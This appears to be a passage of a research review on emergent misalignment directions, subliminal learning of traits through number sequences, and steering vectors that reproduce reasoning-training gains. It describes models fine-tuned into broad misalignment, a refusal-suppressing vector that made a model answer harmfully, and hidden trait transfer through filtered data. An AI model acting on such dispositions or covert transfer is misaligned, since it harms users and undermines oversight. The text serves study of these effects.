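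Studies of the weights support the same conclusion. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that different narrow tasks produce similar weight updates, and that interpolating between the weights of two of the fine-tuned models produces models that are still coherent and broadly misaligned.

But much of the evidence for a shared mechanism comes from the same three datasets, which cover medical, financial and sports advice. Turner and colleagues created them, Haseeb and Tahir used them, and Nadaf studied models trained on them. Each dataset consists of requests for advice followed by bad advice. A mechanism common to all three may be a mechanism for giving bad advice, and may not extend to every kind of emergent misalignment.

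### Directions that do not match

Soligo and colleagues had earlier found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between the misalignment directions of models trained on different datasets. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested for a shared direction while varying the format of the training data. They computed these directions in two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo-3.1 and Qwen2.5, and included datasets written as code. One contained the original bad medical advice rewritten as programming exercises, and another contained unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, rewritten in the same way. The table gives the average similarities across layers.

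| Model | First training set | Second training set | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice | Financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice | Insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | Aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | Medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | Aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

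Datasets in a conversational format gave similar directions even when one was about medicine and the other about taste. Rewriting the medical advice as code reduced the similarity to 0.46.

The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30 per cent, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 per cent.

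The rise is hard to explain as movement along the medical direction. If m is the medical direction and d the insecure-code one, ablating d changes the component of an activation h along m by

−(d · h)(d · m)

Because d and m have a cosine similarity of −0.04, removing a component of 10 along d changes the component along m by only 0.4. The ablation must therefore have worked mainly by some means other than changing the component along m. It may have removed something that suppressed misalignment, much as OpenAI's assistant features do, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

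They also argue against the persona explanation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models misbehaved more on prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern.

This correlation is good evidence against a constant "evil" vector that acts equally on every prompt, but weaker evidence against a single direction. A rank-one update adds (a · x) b, so its output always lies along b but can be larger for inputs x that resemble the training data. A persona that becomes stronger in settings that resemble the training data would also produce this correlation. The main evidence against one shared direction is the low cosine similarities and the failed ablation.

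### How much depends on the data's surface

Dataset format also affected the misalignment rate. When Li and colleagues changed the format without changing the content, the rate fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. It fell whether they turned advice into code or insecure code into advice.

*An Emergent Mirage* reports a different surface effect, linked to answer length, in a Qwen model trained alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The misaligned model seemed to realign after about 40 safe examples and then stayed aligned through a second round of risky training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the second round of risky training made the model misaligned again. Sudden turns in the direction of the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment,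 also did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour.

These results show that a direction computed from "good" and "bad" examples could partly represent length or format, and that a fix for misalignment may work for reasons unrelated to alignment. They don't show that emergent misalignment is itself an artefact of length, because the mismatch was in the safe answers the researchers had generated, and the models still became misaligned in the corrected experiment.

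The meaning of the training data also affects misalignment, even when nothing in the data looks harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts. They compared examples from a model told to assert the false fact with examples describing a coherent world in which it was true. The coherent-world examples caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and the fine-tuned models were generally more misaligned when they still represented the true fact internally.

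This fits the inference account, since knowingly stating a falsehood is dishonest and making a mistake need not be. But it is a problem for attempts to predict misalignment from a direction. The team measured the original model's activations on the two versions of the data along eight persona vectors, including ones for evil and dishonesty. The scores were similar, even though the versions led to different amounts of misalignment. They reflected that the data was false but didn't predict how much misalignment it would cause.

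### Can different directions have the same effect?

Two directions with low cosine similarity can still have similar effects. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for five traits in two models, many geometrically distinct vectors changed behaviour in the same way. Drake and Eberstadt built one persona vector from misaligned and aligned answers and another by a separate method, without using any of their test data. The two vectors overlapped only modestly, but both caused broad misalignment.

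There is a limit to how many perpendicular directions can do this through one shared computation. Suppose later layers respond only to the component along a direction s, and k perpendicular directions each have cosine similarity c with s. Geometry then requires

k c² ≤ 1

With three directions, c can be at most 0.58, so each has to be at least 1.7 times as strong as s to have the same effect. With ten, c can be at most 0.32, so each has to be at least 3.2 times as strong. Several perpendicular vectors can therefore have the same effect, but each has to be stronger than s.

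*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors usually produced a similar average shift at the last layer, whichever layer they were added to. But when the researchers trained three mutually perpendicular vectors, each additional one gave lower accuracy.

A vector can also contain a general part and a specific one. Researchers trained steering vectors for Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each on a single example of malicious code. Combined with a second vector that suppressed refusals, these made the model give harmful answers to the standard questions about unrelated subjects. One vector mostly made the model talk about general villainy, such as conquest, at low strengths, but the answers turned to hacking as the strength increased. Perhaps the general part fits almost any question, while the specific part has to be strong enough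 to override the question's subject. The code in these examples was more openly malicious than the insecure code in the original experiment, and less obvious examples did not seem to work.

One example would normally be too little to teach a model a broad disposition. But a steering vector has so few parameters that it may be unable to memorise the example, so the easiest way for it to make the code more probable is to activate a general concept. This again suggests that the model already had the concept. If so, one-shot vectors are also a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning, which has the capacity to learn narrower solutions.

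A preliminary comparison of six fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also hints at convergence. The average direction for models trained on bad medical advice was about 100 degrees from the average for models trained on profane or malicious text. But adding vectors from the second group made models in the first group more misaligned. The vectors might feed into the same later computation, or they might add a second kind of misalignment that raises the same score.

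To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to follow both vectors through the network. If the vectors feed into one computation, the changes they cause should become more alike in later layers, and ablating the shared part there should stop both effects. Li and colleagues' measurements are a partial test of this. The directions for medical advice and insecure code remained nearly perpendicular at every layer, with similarities between −0.10 and 0.02. Larger differences in format could still hide a small shared part, but in this case researchers have measured convergence only in the judge's score.

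## How can number sequences pass a preference from one model to another?

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any reply that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the rest, without the instruction about owls. The student then tended to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

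In out-of-context reasoning, the training data at least contains clues that a person could follow, such as the distances from an unnamed city to known ones. A list of numbers offers no clue about owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the instruction acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that training on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. (Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs.)

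### The teacher's vector and the student's vector

The team worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained each student with a rank-8 LoRA adapter on 10,000 number sequences. They defined two vectors, each an average over many number prompts x:

v_teacher = mean of [h_original(trait instruction, x) − h_original(neutral instruction, x)]

v_student = mean of [h_student(neutral instruction, x) − h_original(neutral instruction, x)]

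The teacher's vector is the average effect of the instruction on the original model's activations, and the student's vector is the average effect of fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the two rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps for every trait. For students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction, the similarity stayed at about 0.1. Instructions to love different animals might all shift activations similarly, so the team also subtracted the average across traits from each vector. Matching teacher and student vectors were still very similar, while vectors for different traits were typically unrelated.

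They then tested both vectors for necessity and sufficiency.

| Vector | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Remove it while the instructed teacher writes the numbers | New students acquire almost none of the preference |
| Teacher's | Add it to a model without the instruction, and train students on that model's numbers | The students acquire the preference |
| Student's | Add it to the original model | The model expresses the preference much more often |
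| Student's | Reset the student's component along it to the original model's value | More than half of the effect disappears |

The first result is weaker evidence than the second, because anything that stops the teacher from preferring owls should also stop it from passing the preference on. The second shows that a vector alone can change the numbers in a way the student can learn from. The last leaves a sizeable part of the effect unexplained, and adding the student's vector to Qwen did not fully reproduce the preference for cats either. Blank and colleagues therefore say that one vector "primarily" mediates subliminal learning. They also chose the layer and strength separately for each test. In one test they took a vector from layer 10 and added it at every layer, which is a larger intervention than "a single vector" suggests.

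### Why meaningless numbers can carry a meaningful vector

Adding a vector to the residual stream changes the scores of many tokens at once. An owl vector might raise the score of "owl" by 3, raise that of "087" by 0.2 and lower that of "412" by 0.1. Filtering removes the word "owl", but the remaining text still contains "087" slightly more often than it would without the vector. On this account, such side effects pass the preference to the other model.

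A simplified calculation shows why a student would learn the vector from them. For a small vector v, the change in the number scores is roughly Mv, where the matrix M describes how the rest of the network responds. Suppose the student trains a vector u, starting from zero, to make ‖Mu − Mv‖² as small as possible. Its first step is in the direction MᵀMv, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped, and

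v · (MᵀMv) = ‖Mv‖²

This cannot be negative, so the first step goes at least partly towards v whenever v affects the numbers. Real students adjust weights and are trained only on sampled numbers, but Cloud and colleagues show a similar result in theory. Under suitable conditions, a student with the teacher's starting weights moves in a direction aligned with the teacher.

This calculation does not depend on what v means. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors as well as with vectors for traits such as talking like a pirate. Within 1,000 steps, every student learned a shift with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to its teacher's vector. A student's behaviour changed recognisably only if the vector could also change the original model's behaviour. For instance, a student learned a weak vector for baby talk but did not produce much baby talk.

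The cat vector also helps with the training task. When the team added it to the original model at the marker that opens the reply, the teacher's numbers became more probable. The gain was about 32 per cent of the gain from putting the cat instruction in the prompt, so the vector at that one position captures a useful part, though not most, of the instruction's effect on the numbers.

### Transfer between different models

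Another model has its own owl vector v′ and its own matrix M′. Training it on the first model's numbers pushes it towards owls only if (M′v′) · (Mv) is positive, and there is no particular reason for the two vectors' side effects to match. If the second model's owl vector changes the scores of "087" and "412" by −0.1 and 0.1, the dot product is −0.03, and training pushes that model slightly away from owls.

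Blank and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Steering a model with its own trait vectors made text from the same model more probable, but steering OLMo-3-7B made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. When they trained students on numbers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a preference for cats, a student of the same size chose cats 67.7 per cent of the time, up from 2.0 per cent. For students of four other sizes from the same family, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

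Later experiments found weak transfer between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on a million of Qwen's sequences. The Llama model named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few per cent afterwards, while Qwen students trained on the same data named cats in 57 to 80 per cent. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied small Pythia models, which have had no chat training. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students developed a stronger preference than any control student. When the two differed in starting weights and order of training data, 19 per cent did, and their typical gain was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 when the models were the same.

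The calculation above is incomplete. Its product is the same whichever model is the teacher, but Tang and colleagues found that swapping teacher and student can greatly change how much transfers. Across versions of one model saved at different points in its original training, the ability to pass on a preference developed separately from the ability to acquire one. A study posted on LessWrong, *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, reports something similar for five Pythia models trained from different random seeds. It used pairs of ordinary answers instead of numbers. Two of the five models accounted for most of the transfer, and students that matched their teacher had no clear advantage. Perhaps models differ in how strongly their behaviour responds to a vector once they have learned it.

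### Predicting which preferences transfer

If the student learns the teacher's vector, a preference should transfer only when that vector can steer the original model. Blank and colleagues tested this on 16 animals in Qwen. How often steering made the original model name an animal had a correlation of 0.752 with how often a trained student named it. Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those preferences transferred. Peacocks were an exception because the vector steered well but students had not picked up the preference after two passes through the data. After ten passes, students named peacocks about as often as the steered model did.

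The prediction has since failed for two of these animals, rabbits and frogs. Feng and colleagues used the same Qwen model with rank-one adapters and tuned the learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each animal. Both preferences transferred strongly, though only within a narrow range of learning rates and in a single run each. The earlier failures therefore depended at least as much on the training settings as on the animals. It is also possible that these traits have usable vectors and that the difference in means is a poor way to find them.

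The correlation may also have a simpler explanation. Tang and colleagues found that steerability correlated with transfer in Pythia too, but they could no longer detect a link once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference. A teacher with a weak preference has little to pass on, and the vector taken from it will steer weakly.

### Other accounts of the signal

Two earlier explanations focus on the numbers. One, proposed by Zur and colleagues, is *token entanglement*. A model's activations have far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so it cannot set every token's score independently, and raising the score of "owl" also raises the scores of some unrelated numbers. The link works in both directions, so a student that learns to write those numbers more often also becomes more likely to write "owl".

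Schrodi and colleagues found that preferences still transferred when they left the entangled numbers out of training. They traced the signal to *divergence tokens*, the fairly rare tokens in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. When they excluded these tokens from training, the preferences no longer transferred.

Divergence tokens are compatible with a steering vector. They mark where the teacher's vector changes the output enough to matter, and so where the data carries the signal. The vector describes what the student learns from that signal. Entanglement can also be a side effect of the vector, but as a complete explanation it is an alternative to the vector account. If training only raised the score of "cat", the student should also name cats when asked for its least favourite animal, but Blank and colleagues report that it never does.

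Tang and colleagues tested how much of the signal lies in the frequencies of the numbers. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's replies, then built new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. These sequences kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models with a billion parameters. In earlier studies of larger chat models, shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies removed most of the effect. A single vector could produce either pattern. If it favours the same numbers everywhere, it would change their frequencies, but if its effect depends on the preceding numbers, it would affect their order.

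### Does it need low-rank training or a particular optimiser?

Blank and colleagues found that preferences transferred under LoRA but not under full fine-tuning in all three models they tried. Students of steered teachers still learned the steering vector under full fine-tuning, but less consistently. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also reports no transfer under full fine-tuning. With LoRA, transfer peaked at intermediate ranks.

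Both findings depended on the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks. When Feng and colleagues tuned it for each rank, the peak disappeared and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-one student named cats 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 different sequences, students of every rank and fully fine-tuned students all acquired a strong preference for cats. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia.

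The likely reason is that a student can fit the numbers in two ways. It can memorise the sequences, which takes more capacity with each new one, or it can learn the teacher's general bias, which takes the same capacity however many there are. A student with many free parameters and few examples can memorise them. Feng and colleagues found that repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times was a poor substitute for more sequences, as this explanation predicts. Penalising large weight changes also helped, raising a rank-128 student's rate of naming cats from zero to 78 per cent with 10,000 sequences.

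A preference can transfer even when the change to the weights is not simple. In a rank-2 student that had learned to prefer owls, keeping only the strongest direction of the change to each matrix preserved the whole preference. In a student fully fine-tuned on a million sequences, the same reduction cut the rate of naming owls from 86 to 2 per cent, though scaling the remaining direction up to the size of the full change raised it to 52 per cent. A change spread over many directions in the weights might still move the activations along one line, but this test did not measure that.

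The dispute over the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, ended the same way. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, whereas Adam, the usual choice for language models, first divides each gradient by its typical size. With gradients of 100 and 1, SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about the same amount. Blank and colleagues found that gradients on the teacher's numbers have a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector. They argue that under SGD, a few weights with very large gradients dominate the update, so this component has little effect. SGD did not transfer the preference in their experiments, but the preference did transfer when they froze the 10% of weights that Adam slowed down most and trained the others at the same rate.

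Nief and colleagues reported that SGD worked about as well as Adam, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this. The amount of data may explain the difference. Feng and colleagues found that SGD passed on the preference when training used 100,000 different sequences, but not when it repeated 10,000 sequences for the same number of steps. Adam worked even with the repeated sequences. Low rank and Adam both make subliminal learning easier, but neither is necessary.

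### What a constant vector leaves out

The students' shift often varies with context. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students with its default system prompt, a short text before the conversation that introduces the model as Qwen. One group of students named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with that prompt but only 12.9 per cent without it, compared with 8.9 per cent for the original model. For cats and eagles, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, and switching it off only there removed most of it. The adapter seems to add its vector at tokens that appeared in training, which even a rank-one update can do.

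Feng and colleagues tested their student models with the same default prompt as in training, so their results do not show whether more data removes this dependence. The dependence cannot be universal, because the Pythia models acquired preferences without a system prompt or chat markers.

The LessWrong study warns that researchers may find linear explanations because they are the easiest to look for. A single vector is not always enough to produce subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student network that started from the same initial weights and learned only to match those three outputs then classified more than half of the digits correctly. Blank and colleagues repeated this but let the student change only its biases, which amounts to adding fixed vectors. Its accuracy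 stayed near the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

More complicated traits can also pass between language models. Feng and colleagues used a teacher that answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name, and trained students to match its probabilities on number sequences. The habit transferred best when the student's adapter had a rank of 3 to 8, less well at rank 1, and not at all under full fine-tuning. About three directions in the teacher's weight update were needed to reproduce its full preference for French. The study used only one such teacher, so it is unclear whether the best rank for the student depends on the trait or on the adapter that produced the trait in the teacher.

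## Can a few parameters reproduce the gains of reasoning training?

Researchers have reproduced much of what models gain from reasoning training by adding one vector per layer, and in one case by training only 13 numbers. This is more surprising than using a vector to add a disposition, such as a preference for cats or a habit of giving bad advice, because solving mathematical problems is an ability, which seems to need more.

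Most reasoning training uses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program gives a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes each solution more or less probable according to its advantage:

advantage = reward − average reward for that problem

If one of four solutions is correct, its advantage is 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so it can learn only from solutions it sometimes writes itself.

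### Steering vectors trained on mathematics

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* used this kind of training on two models with frozen weights, so only the steering vectors could change. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks.

| Version of the model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Untrained, always taking the most probable token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
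| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the next-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Vectors at all layers recovered about 96 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning in both models, and a vector at the best single layer recovered almost 90 per cent.

Part of this gain needs no training. In every row but the second, the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities (sampling). Always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) closes over a third of the gap for the untrained Qwen model and two thirds for Llama. Random choices reduce accuracy in long solutions. If a solution has 20 steps and each is right 90 per cent of the time, the whole solution is right only 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it is right 36 per cent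 of the time. Training that only made a model more consistent could therefore look like a large improvement in reasoning.

The last-layer vector has the simplest explanation. No layers follow it, so it raises the scores of the same tokens at every position. In Qwen, the token closest to it was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37, and its largest effect was to make "To" more probable as the first word of the answer. The researchers then removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt. This raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain, with both greedy decoding and sampling. Presumably "To" starts a sentence such as "To find the area, we first...", which leads the model to work through the problem.

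The vector one layer earlier works differently, because it passes through one more layer. When the researchers made it skip that layer's attention and enter at the MLP, it kept over half of its gain. They could restore the rest by adding the vector only to the values of a single attention head. Attention weights add up to 1, so adding a constant c to every token's value gives

w₁(v₁ + c) + w₂(v₂ + c) + … = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) + c

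The head passes on the same constant wherever it attends, so the vector does not need to redirect attention (the backdoor vector in Gemma seems to do so). The vector acts mainly through the MLP. Besides "To", it promotes newlines, Python comment markers, and words about process, such as "calculations" in place of "solution". The researchers suggest that such words may keep the model from ending its answer too early.

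The results for Llama were weaker. Its last-layer vector recovered only a fifth of the gain and did not point clearly to any token. It did make "Step" more likely as the first word, and adding "Step" to the prompt also helped. At the next-to-last layer, about 70 per cent of the vector's gain bypassed attention, and no single head accounted for the rest.

The researchers also moved sets of all-layer vectors between related models. The table below gives each result as a percentage of the gain that the receiving model gets from its own vectors.

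| Model receiving the vectors | From the base model | From the Instruct model | From the Math model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 38 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 94 | 100 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36 | 21 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 36 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55 | 100 | −34 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32 | 5 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 28 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74 | 100 | – |

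Most transfers helped, so related models seem to share some of the relevant directions. The −34 per cent result is a loss of one point, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained only 3 points from its own vectors. The base model's own vectors raised its score from 12.0 to 36.4, close to the 35.8 that the Instruct model scored without reasoning training. Much of the base model's gain may therefore come from learning to answer questions the way a chat model does.

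### Newer models and other tasks

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, on science, programming and instruction following as well as mathematics. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, then trained one vector per layer in the original model to imitate the trained one. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. The vectors were much worse at imitating models not trained by reinforcement learning, and in some of those cases training collapsed.

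A fixed vector at a single layer worked well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output. Cai and colleagues then let the vector's strength, but not its direction, vary from token to token. This improved the results at all four of the late layers they tested, while a version with as many parameters but constant strength did not. Vectors in the lower and middle layers therefore seem to rely on later layers to adapt their effect to each token.

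The vectors were not unique either, so there is no single "reasoning direction", though each layer may have a best direction for these tasks. The team trained eight sets of vectors in turn on science questions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first set reached 67.5 per cent accuracy and the eighth still reached 62.0 per cent.

Similar results exist outside language models. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that an image generator improved more with steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning than two versions of it did when trained in the usual way. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how reinforcement learning had shifted the activations of a robot-control model and added that shift to the original model. This recovered 50 to 90 per cent of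 the improvement on three benchmarks, using the best strength for each. The robot result is better evidence about mechanism than gains from vectors trained from scratch, because the shift came from the trained model itself.

### Thirteen parameters

One vector per layer still means about 100,000 trained numbers in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It relies on the fact that any matrix W is a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes along one direction of the output. TinyLoRA takes the two strongest pieces and learns a small correction to how they combine:

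W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

The columns of V are the pieces' two input directions, the columns of U are their two output directions, and Σ holds their strengths. All three matrices come from W. The P matrices are random, fixed and two by two. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many matrices in the network can share.

Thirteen parameters can therefore change activations along many more than 13 directions. Suppose a single trained number t controls two layers, so that one adds t(a₁ · x)b₁ and the other adds t(a₂ · x)b₂. Changing t moves activations along two directions, by amounts that depend on the input. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices in each, or 196 in all, and the update to each matrix can change its output along two directions. The 13 parameters can thus control changes along as many as 392 directions, so an update with few parameters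 may still have a complicated effect on the activations.

On GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics word problems, reinforcement learning with 13 parameters raised this model's accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent. With one parameter, accuracy rose by about 4 points, and with 120 it reached 95 per cent. Supervised training on written solutions raised it only to 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120.

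Morris and colleagues explain the difference by how much information a model must absorb under each method. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit per solution. A written solution contains many tokens, and supervised training pushes the model to make all of them more probable, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar argument for why LoRA of very low rank can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. The comparison is partly confounded because the model did not write the supervised solutions. Training on its own correct solutions might need fewer parameters.

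### How much of the gain is format?

In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and used a different prompt. They report that the same untrained model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K in that set, rather than 76 per cent.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 25.7 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
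| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 27.1 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 37.1 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 38.6 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

From this starting point, 13 parameters add 3.6 points on GSM8K instead of 15. The two untrained scores come from the same model, so the 12-point difference between them must come from the prompt, the way the model picks tokens, or how the test extracts the answer, not from mathematical ability. The reward required an exact match, so a correct answer in the wrong format counted as wrong. A few parameters may be enough to correct the format, and most of the headline gain on GSM8K could come from this.

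The harder benchmarks are more convincing. If every GSM8K error in the second setup was a failure of format, the model got the format wrong in 11.8 per cent of its answers. At that rate, fixing the format would raise its score on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, from 30.0 to 34.0 per cent (30.0/0.882). After training with 13 parameters, it reached 54.5 per cent. On MATH-500, however, the same calculation gives 73.2 per cent, close to the 74.6 per cent that the model reached. Format failures might also be more common on hard problems, where longer solutions are more likely to run out of space. The untrained and fully trained scores come from another paper, which adds some uncertainty.

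Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, repeated the method on ten models and measured accuracy with both sampling and greedy decoding. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, training 64 parameters raised sampled accuracy on GSM8K from 64.9 to 80.7 per cent, but greedy accuracy only from 88.0 to 89.0. On MATH-500, sampled accuracy rose from 43.5 to 57.9 per cent and greedy accuracy from 64.0 to 68.0. On both benchmarks, the trained model with sampling still scored lower than the untrained model with greedy decoding. So in this model the tiny updates mostly made it give good answers more consistently. Training 81 million parameters with LoRA raised sampled accuracy on MATH-500 further, to 72.0 per cent.

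The effect also depended on the model. With up to four parameters, base models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families improved by at most 1.9 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved more, for example by 7.9 points on GSM8K with greedy decoding. But for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model used for the 13-parameter result, Kulkarni and colleagues could not distinguish the gains from noise, and even LoRA added only 2.9 points on MATH-500. They allowed at most 1,024 tokens per solution, which rules out gains from much longer reasoning. This may be one reason Morris and colleagues found a larger improvement. The two results suggest that the size of the gain depends heavily on how it is measured.

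### A rank-one adapter and a direction for backtracking

Larger models can also learn to reason from another model's solutions. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) used supervised rather than reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. They compared a rank-one adapter on every matrix with full fine-tuning.

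| Benchmark | Untrained | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73 per cent |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86 per cent |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90 per cent |

The adapter's change to each matrix is rank one, but the full adapter has 448 such components, each with its own direction and input-dependent strength, and several million parameters in total. Some components were active on recognisable text, such as the word "Wait" or single-letter variables. Removing all the MLP components did far more damage than removing all the attention components.

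The team tried to confirm the role of individual directions by steering the model along them, without clear success. They had to push over 50 times as hard as the adapter normally does to see a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait" and reconsider its work. So the adapter reproduces the gain, but no one has shown that any single direction in it does. If the gain depends on many small pushes at the right tokens, we should expect a constant push along one direction to fail.

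Reasoning models often *backtrack*, meaning they reconsider a line of reasoning. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, investigated where this behaviour comes from, using a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on R1's solutions. They took the model's average activation at layer 10 about 8 to 13 tokens before it backtracked and subtracted its overall average activation. Then they computed the same difference for the original Llama reading the same text. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

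Adding the original model's vector to the reasoning model increased backtracking about as much as adding the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector made the original model backtrack. The vector does not directly promote the word "Wait", so it probably represents something more abstract, such as doubt, though the experiments do not identify what. The original model also represents this concept, but only the reasoning model has learned to backtrack in response to it.

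The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It was often active in text where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. It worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Even random noise made the reasoning model write "Wait" noticeably more often, though not as often as the vector did. The study covers only one reasoning model.

### Eliciting an ability and creating one

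Training elicits an ability when it makes a model use something its weights can already compute, and creates one when it adds knowledge or a computation the model lacked. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the elicitation view in its subtitle, which calls reasoning training with RL "sparse policy selection, not capability learning".

The case for elicitation is strong for the part of the gain that tiny updates recover. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, far too few to store a method for solving equations. When a vector improves a frozen model, the original weights still perform all the algebra. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

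We can learn a lot about what a model learned earlier from how little further training it needs. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones, as we would expect if they already had more ability for training to bring out.

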